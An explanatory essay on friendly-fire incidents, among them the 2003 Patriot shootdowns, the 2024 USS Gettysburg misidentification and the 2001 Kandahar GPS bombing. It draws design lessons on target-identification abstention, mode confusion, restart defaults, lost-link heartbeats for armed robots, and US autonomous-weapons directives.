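The Army later restricted how Patriot engages aircraft. According to Brookings, its manual allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This reform would not necessarily have protected the Tornado. The software had it down as an anti-radiation missile, so the same mistake that made it a target would also have sent it to the faster mode with less human control. (A Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 eleven days later, after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile.)

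### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later, early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in the Red Sea, even though the US Navy had a newer encrypted IFF, Mode 5, and data networks on which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions. The Navy published its investigation on December 4, 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors challenging a decision they think is wrong) and poor cohesion across the strike group.

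Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, but it had operated with them on only seven of the previous 45 days. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and that its watch team didn't understand when the aircraft would return or by what route.

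The identification systems were in poor condition:

- IFF had failed and been restarted five times in the previous five hours, and the crew had not reported those failures to the strike group, writes Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*. In the preceding week the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day, where the design allows none.
- Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their own position and identity, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, Air Force Times reports. It had been unreliable for weeks.
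- A helicopter landing on the cruiser forced the crew to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shooting, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was also malfunctioning, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

While the jets were returning, a new watch team took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The team didn't know that IFF was faulty, The Washington Times (2025) reports, and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. At 23:23 GMT it detected two tracks, which were F/A-18F Super Hornets on their way to the carrier. The display showed them as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

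A calculation shows the crew's mistake about IFF. Suppose they thought a track was equally likely to be a missile or a jet before they considered IFF, and that silence is 50 times as likely from a missile when IFF is working. Silence then raises the probability of a missile to 98 percent, well above an 80 percent threshold. But if the ship's own equipment is failing to receive or display replies, a friend appears as silent as a missile, so silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 50 percent. The crew needed to know whether their own equipment was working to tell which case applied.

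Gettysburg's crew announced on the radio that they were engaging and fired an SM-2 missile in what the ship's captain believed was self-defence. According to Shukla, the first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The jet's crew had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment for landing. They saw the launch, assumed the target was a drone or a cruise missile, and ejected when the SM-2 turned towards them. Rescuers recovered both crew members.

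About 40 seconds after the first launch, the cruiser fired at the second jet, which was some five nautical miles behind the first. The jet's pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him after its motor had burned out. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

The strike group worked by "command by negation", a form of control by veto in which a subordinate acts unless a superior orders otherwise. Here the veto failed. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had called a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier's battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports, while other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. With 40 seconds between launches, only an almost immediate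 order could have prevented the second shot. Investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

Navy investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that watch crews across the group had the information and time to prevent it. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, puts much more blame on software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account written before the Navy published its findings, he argues that undisclosed faults in the ship's computers delayed IFF and other identification messages and made the engagement inevitable.

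Eyer's own account makes "inevitable" seem too strong. He writes that one operator on the cruiser received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced, that another recognised its radar emissions but reported them only by pressing a button, and that someone on the carrier radioed that it was friendly. Any of them might have prevented the shot by speaking up more forcefully. Eyer also says that the ship's missile system will not fire at a target giving a positive Mode 5 reply. If so, the cruiser had an interlock against this mistake, but the interlock depended on receiving a reply, and the reply was lost.

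His emphasis on software is still partly justified. A Navy officer quoted by TWZ said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the ships' air-defence system.

The same false belief made both jets targets. The base-rate calculation is weak here because it gives only an average, and false alarms may arrive together. If a ship's IFF fails, every friendly aircraft within range will seem to stop replying at once. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack on March 1, 2026. All six crew survived, and the command said the cause was under investigation. Air Data News cites press reports, based on preliminary findings, that a single Kuwaiti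 F/A-18 may have fired at all three, which would mean one pilot repeated the same error.

### "Unknown" as an answer

Engineers can let identification software abstain, so that it outputs "unknown" whenever the evidence is too weak for either "hostile" or "friendly".

Abstaining also has a drawback, such as the delay while somebody takes a second look. Suppose the penalty is 4 for wrongful fire, 1 for wrongful hold and 0.1 for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that the target is hostile, holding fire has an expected penalty of *p*, which is the lowest of the three when *p* is below 10 percent. Firing has an expected penalty of 4 × (1 − *p*), which is the lowest when *p* is above 97.5 percent. Between those two values the classifier should output "unknown". The "hostile" labels from the Iraq example, which were right 69 percent of the time, would all fall in that band.

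The benefit of abstaining depends on whether the classifier abstains on the tracks it would misidentify. Suppose it would misidentify 39 of 1,000 tracks if it had to label them all. If it abstains on 100 tracks, including 30 of those 39, it makes nine errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 3.9 percent to 1 percent. If it abstains on 100 tracks at random, the rate doesn't fall on average. People have to deal with the 100 unknowns in either case, so a low error rate means little without the share of tracks the classifier labeled.

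A classifier can abstain on the right cases only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Calibration on a test set may not hold on a battlefield. If the software that gives one friendly sortie in 10,000 a false "hostile" label were tested on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, its "hostile" labels would be right 99.99 percent of the time, and engineers could justifiably set the display to show that number. Over Iraq in 2003, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, the same label on the same evidence would have been right 69 percent of the time. Engineers can correct the figure by recalculating it with the new odds, but they need a realistic estimate of how many friends and enemies are present.

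Unfamiliar objects cause a different error. A classifier trained only on jets, helicopters and cruise missiles has to divide its confidence among those three, so it may call a new type of drone a cruise missile with 95 percent confidence. One remedy is for the classifier to measure how far each new object lies from its training examples and abstain beyond a set distance. This can flag an ally's unusual aircraft, but it does little against a good decoy, which is built to resemble something in the training data.

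Firing at an empty decoy wastes ammunition and may reveal the gun's position, but a hostile object disguised as a friend is more dangerous because the gun lets it through. If a weapon holds fire on unknown targets, an enemy who can manage neither deception may still be able to keep it from firing by jamming its sensors until every track is classified as unknown.

A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that before an army can buy targeting and identification software, the software should have to pass trials that include equipment from allies outside NATO, captured or repurposed vehicles, false signals, and lost communications that leave it with stale data. According to the commentary, programme managers can currently acknowledge a weakness that testers have found and field the system anyway as an "acceptable risk". The proposal is not backed by trial results. The Gettysburg case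 gives it some support, because the Navy did not discover how widespread the IFF problem was until it was already in combat.

That case also shows that an "unknown" label doesn't stop anyone from firing. The cruiser's display marked both jets as unknown, but the crew still took them for missiles. So a designer has to specify how the label affects the switch. On the depot robot, "unknown" could keep the gun in "ready", turn on a floodlight, play a spoken warning and disable the operator's approve button until a second sensor supports the identification. Disabling the button would prevent some hasty shots, but it would also cause a wrongful hold if the second sensor were broken and the figure at the fence were a raider.

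### When nobody has time to take over

If a man walks towards the fence from 60 metres away, the depot's operator has about 40 seconds to answer a query. A ship's crew may have much less time when a missile approaches. If no human can take over before the last moment for a useful shot, the machine has to either fire or hold fire without knowing what the target is.

If the weapon holds fire while it abstains, abstaining has the same consequences as a hold output. The third output then helps only if something useful happens during the wait. More sensor data may be enough, as the British finding about the Tornado's changing flight path suggests.

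How long the machine can wait before firing depends on how soon the target will arrive and how long an interceptor takes to launch and reach it. In a hypothetical case, a possible cruise missile is 15 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 300 metres a second, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. If launching an interceptor takes five seconds and its flight takes 15, the ship can wait 30 seconds. Waiting the full 30 seconds leaves no time for a second shot if the first misses. If the radar first detects the same object at six kilometres, the object will arrive in 20 seconds and the ship has no time to wait.

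While it waits, a ship can also use defences that would do a friendly aircraft little harm, such as jamming or releasing a cloud of foil strips to confuse a missile's radar. Because a real missile may then miss, holding fire is less dangerous, and firing should require more certainty that the target is hostile. A gun on a fence has fewer alternatives to shooting at the target, though a locked gate and a warning shot into an empty bank of earth may partly serve the same purpose.

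Once the deadline arrives, the best default depends on how likely an unknown track is to be hostile. Suppose the classifier abstains on one real missile in three and on one friendly sortie in a thousand. Over Iraq in 2003, it would have marked three missiles and 41 friendly aircraft "unknown", so an unknown track would have had about a 7 percent chance of being hostile. Firing on unknowns would have endangered 41 friendly aircraft to stop three missiles. In the raid with 30 missiles and 100 friendly sorties, the classifier would mark ten missiles and, on average, 0.1 friendly aircraft "unknown". An unknown track would then be hostile about 99 percent of the time, and holding fire would let the ten missiles through.

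A commander could reasonably choose opposite defaults for those two situations, but would have to notice when one changed into the other. Gettysburg's crew had been under real missile attack that evening, and the next two tracks were friendly jets returning.

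## When the operator is wrong about the mode

If a crew is wrong about which mode a weapon is in, a cautious, sensible order can kill someone. This error, called mode confusion, occurs when an operator believes a machine is in one state but it is in another, so an action that would be correct in the assumed state has the wrong effect.

Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a household example. Someone presses the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but the remote is in TV mode, so the television turns off. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to a separate remote for each device, despite the clutter.

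Mode confusion can also cause a wrongful hold. If the depot robot's operator thinks it is in veto mode when it actually needs his consent to fire, he may watch raiders cut the fence and not give consent because he expects the robot to fire without it.

### Origins in the cockpit

Research on mode confusion grew out of airliners whose computers could fly the same manoeuvre in several ways. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, argue that this flexibility requires the pilot to know more about the system and to keep track of which mode it is in. They tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Only four responded correctly to an aborted take-off, and most of the 20 did not understand what the automatic throttle was doing. When the signal that guides the final descent vanished from the display, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking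 straight at the instrument.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. A designer can address either one, but the machine is probably the better place to start, because anyone who supervises a weapon for long enough will eventually lose track of its mode.

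Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software safety, and her colleagues identified six design features that can lead to mode confusion. On the depot robot they might look like this:

- Ambiguous interface: a green lamp means "gun blocked" on one screen and "target approved" on another.
- Inconsistent behaviour: the stop button ends the attack in one mode and only pauses the countdown in another.
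- Indirect mode transition: the robot switches itself from consent to veto when it detects several intruders.
- Missing feedback: nothing on the operator's console changes when it does so.
- Limits on the operator's authority: in veto mode, the software ignores his command to point the gun elsewhere.
- Unintended side effect: switching on the floodlight also restarts the countdown.

In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapt a hazard analysis method to look for sources of mode confusion. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) uses software to compare the machine's states with the operator's picture of them.

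### Patriot's two engagement modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode as control by consent and its automatic mode as control by veto. Hawley had more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-total automation was reasonable there because the computer had to respond to the first salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, but its automatic mode is still largely all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the computer's decisions. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Scuds in the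 1991 Gulf War because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in every step, and the Army came to rely on it after the war.

A Patriot battery also has automatic and manual modes for identifying targets, and its launchers can be in standby or ready. Three settings with two positions each give eight combinations. Someone who knows two of the settings may still be wrong about whether the battery can fire by itself.

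### The Navy jet over Iraq, April 2003

After a Patriot destroyed the British Tornado in March 2003, commanders apparently wanted another check before any further shot. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could keep classifying tracks, but it couldn't engage one until someone returned a launcher to ready.

A second look was justified because false missile tracks were common. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, describes a contractor bursting into a Patriot operations centre in Kuwait before the invasion, shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the reporters that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18.

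Just after midnight on April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 over south-central Iraq when Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery's position, and several batteries seemed to be tracking the missile. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired, killing White.

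| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in standby | The battery cannot fire | The battery cannot fire, but the software goes on classifying tracks |
| Launchers in ready | The battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement | The battery fires at a track classified as a missile unless someone stops it |
| Effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" | A preparation | An order to fire, if the software already has a target |

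"Standby" and "ready" here describe only Patriot's launchers. "Ready" is always a hold state on the depot robot, but a Patriot battery with ready launchers is in a hold state only in semi-automatic mode.

The crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the track was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, Riggs reports, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. In semi-automatic mode, the crew could have checked after readying the launchers and before authorising the shot.

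Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no missile, and as the interceptor neared the end of its flight, its seeker searched for a target and found White's jet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley also wrote, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), that the system had misclassified the jet. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be settled, but the director made the same mode error in either version.

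### How the safeguard became a trigger

Standby blocked the launchers, as the commanders intended. Without it, a battery in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the same track sooner. But standby also changed what an order to ready the launchers could do. The order can't cause a shot if the launchers are always in ready, but it removes the last barrier to firing if they are in standby while the software is still finding targets.

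The mode was designed to fire unless an operator vetoed the shot. The commanders were in effect adding a requirement for human consent, and they used a control meant for another purpose to give it. "Ready" sounds like the step before a decision to fire, and in semi-automatic mode it is.

Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. A battalion-level display of each battery's mode would help a director who didn't know. A director who forgot might not look at the display, so a separate control for firing would be better protection.

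Switching the batteries to semi-automatic would have left crews time to consent to an engagement, if the estimates in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), are right. It estimates 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the target, and another 20 to select a launcher and load the data, a total of 50 to 100 seconds. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes. The estimates are rough, though, and Hawley judges a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too fast for direct human participation. As a compromise, the computer could prepare the whole engagement and then wait for one press of a button labelled "fire", which is close to what the commanders seem to have wanted from standby.

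After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. Hawley says that getting approval was often too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

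### Could someone have stopped the missile?

Patriot's operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both shoot-downs did what the Army had trained them to do, and he has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F-18.

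Some evidence supports the board. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen also showed a friendly jet, flown by White's flight leader, as a ballistic missile. Riggs reports that officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and so did not fire. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary found violations of standard launch procedures but did not explain them.

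But Alpha Battery was further to the rear and had more time. Echo Battery's screen showed a missile falling on its own position, and according to Riggs, the display showed the target as destroyed only a few seconds after launch. In those seconds the director would have had to notice that missiles were flying without an order to fire, work out why, and decide that the target was false. Hawley's objection seems stronger, at least about blame.

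The board's finding may still be useful to people who write procedures. A launch that nobody meant to order is evidence that somebody is wrong about the mode. Crews could treat it as a reason to abort at once and investigate afterwards when no raid is under way, but aborting this readily during a raid would waste interceptors and let real missiles through.

### What a machine does after a restart

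Equipment can also change mode when it loses power, without any command from its user. A friendly-fire bombing in Afghanistan on December 5, 2001, reportedly began this way.

Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, describes an American air controller north of Kandahar who was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the position of a Taliban outpost. He had already calculated it in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18. A B-52 bomber needed it in decimal degrees, so he calculated it again and recorded the result, and then the battery died. When he replaced the battery, the receiver restarted showing its own coordinates. He read these to the bomber without realising what they were, and a 2,000-pound guided bomb hit a command post occupied by American soldiers and their Afghan allies. The survivors included Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan leaders were about to name as interim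 prime minister.

The bombing is well documented, but the evidence for the battery explanation is weak. Loeb attributed it to one unnamed senior defence official, and US Central Command declined to comment. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same cause, also from unnamed officials, possibly including the same person, and the military's investigation was still open. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* later repeated the story but said the receiver itself transmitted the wrong position to the bomber. Both 2002 newspaper accounts say the controller passed it on, which would mean that a human saw the numbers and didn't catch the error.

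Three American soldiers died, but sources disagree on how many Afghans were killed. Loeb reports five, Frontline's *Friendly Fire* at least 23, and the Los Angeles Times about 25.

If the explanation is right, the receiver worked as its designers intended. Showing the user's own position by default is sensible for navigation, because a lost soldier needs it, but dangerous for targeting, because a friend's coordinates look just like an enemy's. After a restart, a target field should be empty, so that the user has no coordinates to read out.

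An armed robot that loses power for a second poses a similar problem. Its designers can make it restart in its last state, a factory setting or a hold state. If the depot robot was in "authorised" when the power failed, restarting in that state would restore an approval for a track it had stopped watching. A factory setting of veto would be just as bad if the operator had chosen consent. Starting in a hold state avoids both dangers. The robot can keep its map and fault log through the restart, but it should discard every approval.

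This default also has a drawback, because an operator who hasn't noticed the restart will think the gun is still available. This mode confusion can lead to a wrongful hold. The console therefore has to warn him of the restart and keep the warning up until he acknowledges it.

### Four rules for designers

The cockpit research and the two accidents support four rules:

1. One control has one effect. A command that readies a launcher should never also fire it. Patriot's engineers could, for example, make "ready" switch the battery to semi-automatic, so that the command is always a preparation. Crews would then need a separate control to restore automatic mode.
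2. Every entry to a fire-enabled state needs fresh consent. Somebody must give it by an action with no other purpose, and any engagement that the software prepared while the weapon was blocked should lapse. During a heavy raid, one consent could open a period of automatic fire, so the rule doesn't demand a decision for every missile.
3. Restart means hold. The weapon comes back with no approvals and no target.
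4. The mode is always on display to everyone whose orders depend on it. "Will fire by itself" is harder to misread than "auto". A hold state needs its own visible signal, because people are slow to notice that a signal has gone missing. The display should also report the measured state of the gun, since the last command may not have reached it.

Either of the first two rules would have prevented the automatic launch on April 2 and given the crew a chance to check the track's speed before deciding whether to fire. White might still have been killed, because the track looked convincingly like a missile on the screens and the crew could have chosen to fire at it.

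The Department of Defense directive of 2023 goes part of the way towards these rules:

| Rule | Nearest requirement in the directive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One control has one effect | "Clear procedures" for activating and deactivating functions | The same procedure may have different effects in different modes |
| Fresh consent to enter a fire-enabled state | A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or get more operator input | Whether each return to a fire-enabled state needs its own consent |
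| Restart means hold | The design must minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Which state the weapon enters after a restart |
| The mode is always on display | "Transparent feedback on system status", and an interface that indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform | Whether an officer who gives orders from another headquarters needs the same display |

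The fourth rule is the closest match. To show its operators which actions the system would perform, a Patriot console would have had to display a warning that a ready launcher would fire by itself. But the directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, and the person who needed that warning in 2003 was a director giving orders to the batteries from elsewhere.

The directive counts faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, so a case like White's would qualify even if every component had worked. It also requires the armed services to review training and tactics periodically. However, it calls for new testing when the weapon or its operating environment changes, whereas the standby safeguard needed no new software or machine state. Commanders introduced the safeguard by changing procedure, and it was in use within eleven days of the Tornado's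 loss.

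## What the robot should do when the link is lost

A display of the robot's true mode helps only while the robot and its operator can exchange messages. Hills, flat batteries and crowded frequencies break radio links, and enemies jam them. When the link is lost, the robot needs a way to detect that nobody can reach it and a rule, which its designers set beforehand, for what to do next.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

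Silence on a radio link may only mean that the operator has no orders to give. Engineers therefore have the operator's console send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals even when the operator does nothing. The robot restarts a timer each time a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost.

Take a drone that flies at 30 metres a second, gets one heartbeat a second and declares the link lost when five in a row have failed to arrive. If the link fails just after a heartbeat, the fifth miss comes five seconds later, and by then the drone has travelled 150 metres. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more false alarms. The table assumes that a working link loses one heartbeat in ten at random:

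| Misses in a row before the drone reacts | Longest delay (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 324 an hour |
| 2 | 2 | 60 | 32 an hour |
| 3 | 3 | 90 | 3 an hour |
| 5 | 5 | 150 | 1 every 31 hours |

Real links are usually worse than this, because losses cluster. A drone that spends four seconds behind a block of flats misses about four heartbeats in a row, even if the link is good on either side. The timeout should therefore be longer than the gaps that are normal on the route, and the length of those gaps can't be worked out from an average loss rate.

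Sending heartbeats faster also shortens the delay. At ten a second, five misses take half a second, in which the robot flies 15 metres. But there are ten times as many chances for a run of five losses, so at the same loss rate a false alarm comes about every three hours. Constant transmission also makes it easier for an enemy to locate the operator.

A heartbeat shows that the console and the radio work, but a console that sends heartbeats automatically will keep sending them after its operator has fainted. The console could instead send them only while the operator holds a switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressing. The link may also fail in one direction, so that the robot receives every heartbeat while its video no longer reaches the operator. Each side's heartbeat should therefore include the number of the last one it received from the other. Heartbeats also need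 a cryptographic signature, or an enemy could keep a robot armed by imitating its operator.

### Silence under consent and under veto

Silence from the depot robot's operator blocks a shot if the robot needs consent to fire, but permits one if the robot may fire unless the operator vetoes it. Heartbeats, which are regular signals confirming that the link works, make the veto mode safer because they let the robot distinguish an operator who doesn't object from one who can't. The robot can then treat silence as permission only while the heartbeats continue, and hold fire when they stop.

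Aborting when the link is lost works only if the robot detects the loss before it fires. The depot robot's countdown in veto mode lasts five seconds. If the timeout is also five seconds and the link fails as the countdown begins, the robot fires at about the moment it detects the failure. With a two-second timeout, it would abort three seconds before the shot. But if the link failed in the last two seconds, the robot would still fire, even if the operator pressed stop before the countdown ended.

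Engineers can close most of that gap by including in every heartbeat whether the operator has pressed stop, and by making the robot wait, when the countdown ends, for one more heartbeat sent after that moment. The robot can then miss a stop command only if the operator presses the button during the fraction of a second when the final heartbeat is in transit. But the robot also can't fire without a working link, so one lost heartbeat delays the shot by a second, and jamming prevents it altogether.

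This turns the veto into something close to consent, except that the console sends permission automatically unless the operator intervenes. An enemy can disarm the robot by jamming the link, a familiar weakness of holding fire by default, but can no longer use jamming to make the robot operate unsupervised while armed. That seems a good trade for a machine gun on a fence. A ship's crew can mostly avoid the dilemma by running a cable from the console to the gun. Commanders of a remote missile battery might still want it to fire without a link during a raid, but they would be approving an unsupervised weapon for as long as the jamming lasts.

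Designers may soon face this choice for more weapons. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate the actions. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so the passage seems to describe a future direction rather than weapons already in use. If the armed forces adopt such systems, they will need to decide for each one whether it may still initiate actions when humans can no longer monitor it.

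### The Two Generals problem

Better radios and more confirmations reduce the uncertainty about what the other side has received, but they can't remove it. Computer scientists explain why with a story about two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy town. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time for the attack, but won't attack until he knows the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but won't attack until he knows it arrived, and so on.

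No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. If some exchange could, there would be a shortest one that did. The enemy may capture the last messenger in that exchange. The general who sent him can't tell, so he attacks either way, and for the plan to be safe the other general must attack either way too. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

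The depot has the same problem when its guards take over a stretch of fence from the robot. The robot should hold fire if and only if the guards go out. If they go out while it can still fire, it may shoot them, and if it holds fire while they are still inside, nobody defends the fence.

If the link loses one message in ten in each direction, an operator who sends a single recall has an 81 percent chance of receiving an acknowledgement. He then knows that the recall arrived, but the robot cannot confirm that its acknowledgement reached him. If he hears nothing, there is a 47 percent chance that the robot received the recall and only the acknowledgement was lost. Repeating the recall helps against random losses, since five in a row would all fail only once in 100,000 tries, but a jammer can block all five.

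Designers can't eliminate both errors, but they can choose which one remains. The robot should hold fire as soon as a recall arrives, without waiting for a reply, and keep holding until it gets a new order. The guards should go out only after the robot acknowledges the recall. If either message is lost, the guards stay inside, so they don't walk in front of a live gun. If the lost message is the acknowledgement, the fence also goes undefended for a while, because the robot is already holding fire.

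If the robot holds fire whenever heartbeats stop, the operator also has a way to recall it that no jammer can block. The operator stops sending heartbeats, waits slightly longer than the timeout, and can then send the guards out without an acknowledgement from the robot. This avoids the Two Generals problem because it relies on a clock in the robot instead of a message to it. It still depends on the clock working and on nobody forging heartbeats, and it can't be used with a weapon designed to carry on when heartbeats stop.

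### What each response risks

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for robots that work with people, from 14 standards, regulations and research papers. In its example of a failure response, the robot enters a safe mode, alerts the human, or does both. If the link is lost, the robot's alert would not arrive, so the robot needs a safe mode that works unaided, and the console has to raise its own alarm when the robot's heartbeat signals stop.

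For an armed robot, the usual candidates for that safe mode have very different costs:

| Response | What it offers | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: block the gun and, on the ground, stand still | No new shots; easy to reverse | The people it protects lose their cover; the enemy may capture the robot |
| Loiter: circle and wait for the link | Time for a brief fault to clear | It uses up the battery, possibly inside the jammed area where the link cannot return |
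| Return: go back to a set point | The owner may recover the robot | It may lead the enemy to the operator, or fly a live warhead towards friends who can't identify it |
| Finish the approved attack | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can call the attack off or correct its aim |
| Destroy itself | The enemy captures neither the weapon nor its software | Fragments may hit people nearby; a false alarm costs a robot |

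Returning sends an aircraft towards friendly air defences silent and unannounced, although it seems the mildest of these options. The air defence crews may also be out of contact, as the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado partly was.

Designers can combine several responses, each with its own timeout. The less disruptive and more reversible the action, the shorter its timeout can be. On the link in the table above, a robot that blocked its gun at the second missed heartbeat would have it blocked only about 1 percent of the time. A drone set to destroy itself at the fifth miss would do so after about 31 hours of flight on average, even with no enemy in the area. A sensible design might therefore have the drone block its weapon after two seconds, circle after five, turn for home after a minute and destroy itself only if it was about to come down where the enemy could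 capture it.

If the link comes back, the depot robot should stay in hold, as it should after a restart, until the operator has seen a current picture and given fresh consent. Otherwise a link that kept dropping and returning would switch the robot in and out of a fire-enabled state several times a minute.

### The American rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive set an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by or integrated with unmanned platforms. Engineers had to design them so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage targets that no authorised human operator had previously selected.

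The rule restricts which targets the weapon may attack, but it doesn't require the weapon to hold fire. A drone that has lost its link may go home, circle, or finish its attack on a target that an operator chose before the link failed. The depot robot may fire at the one track its operator has approved, but it may not target another person at the fence.

The rule was also not an absolute ban, since a weapon that fell outside it could still go ahead with senior approval. The directive does not require a human to take part in every decision to use lethal force against a person, though CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes the four-star head of Army Futures Command, who believed in 2021 that it did.

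When the Department of Defense reissued the directive in 2023, it dropped the sentence on lost communications.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications | It must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| Weapon that can also select its own targets | Senior approval, unless it falls within a listed exemption | The same, and the text now names weapons with both kinds of mode |
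| Weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended | It ends the engagement or asks a human, if time runs out | The same, with limits of area and other constraints added |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those that defend manned bases from a fixed position, or manned platforms from on board | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons that defend unmanned vehicles |

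Most of the old rule survives indirectly. A semi-autonomous weapon is still one meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to look for new targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and it needs senior approval unless an exemption applies. The requirement to end an engagement or ask the operator is also stricter when the link is lost, because ending the engagement is then the only option.

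The change mainly made the requirement less clear. An engineer could test a weapon against the 2012 sentence by cutting the link and checking that the weapon attacked no new targets, but has to derive that test from the definitions in the 2023 text. The department also made the change just as it extended its exemptions to supervised weapons stationed farther from the people they defend, and these weapons may depend more on their links.

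The directive's 2023 definitions can support a stricter reading for supervised weapons. Under them, operators must be able to step in and end an engagement "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the listed causes of failure include jamming and degraded communications. Read literally, this means a remote weapon that keeps firing while a jammer blocks the stop command wouldn't count as operator-supervised, and would lose the exemption that depends on supervision. The directive doesn't state this conclusion, so a programme office could dispute it.

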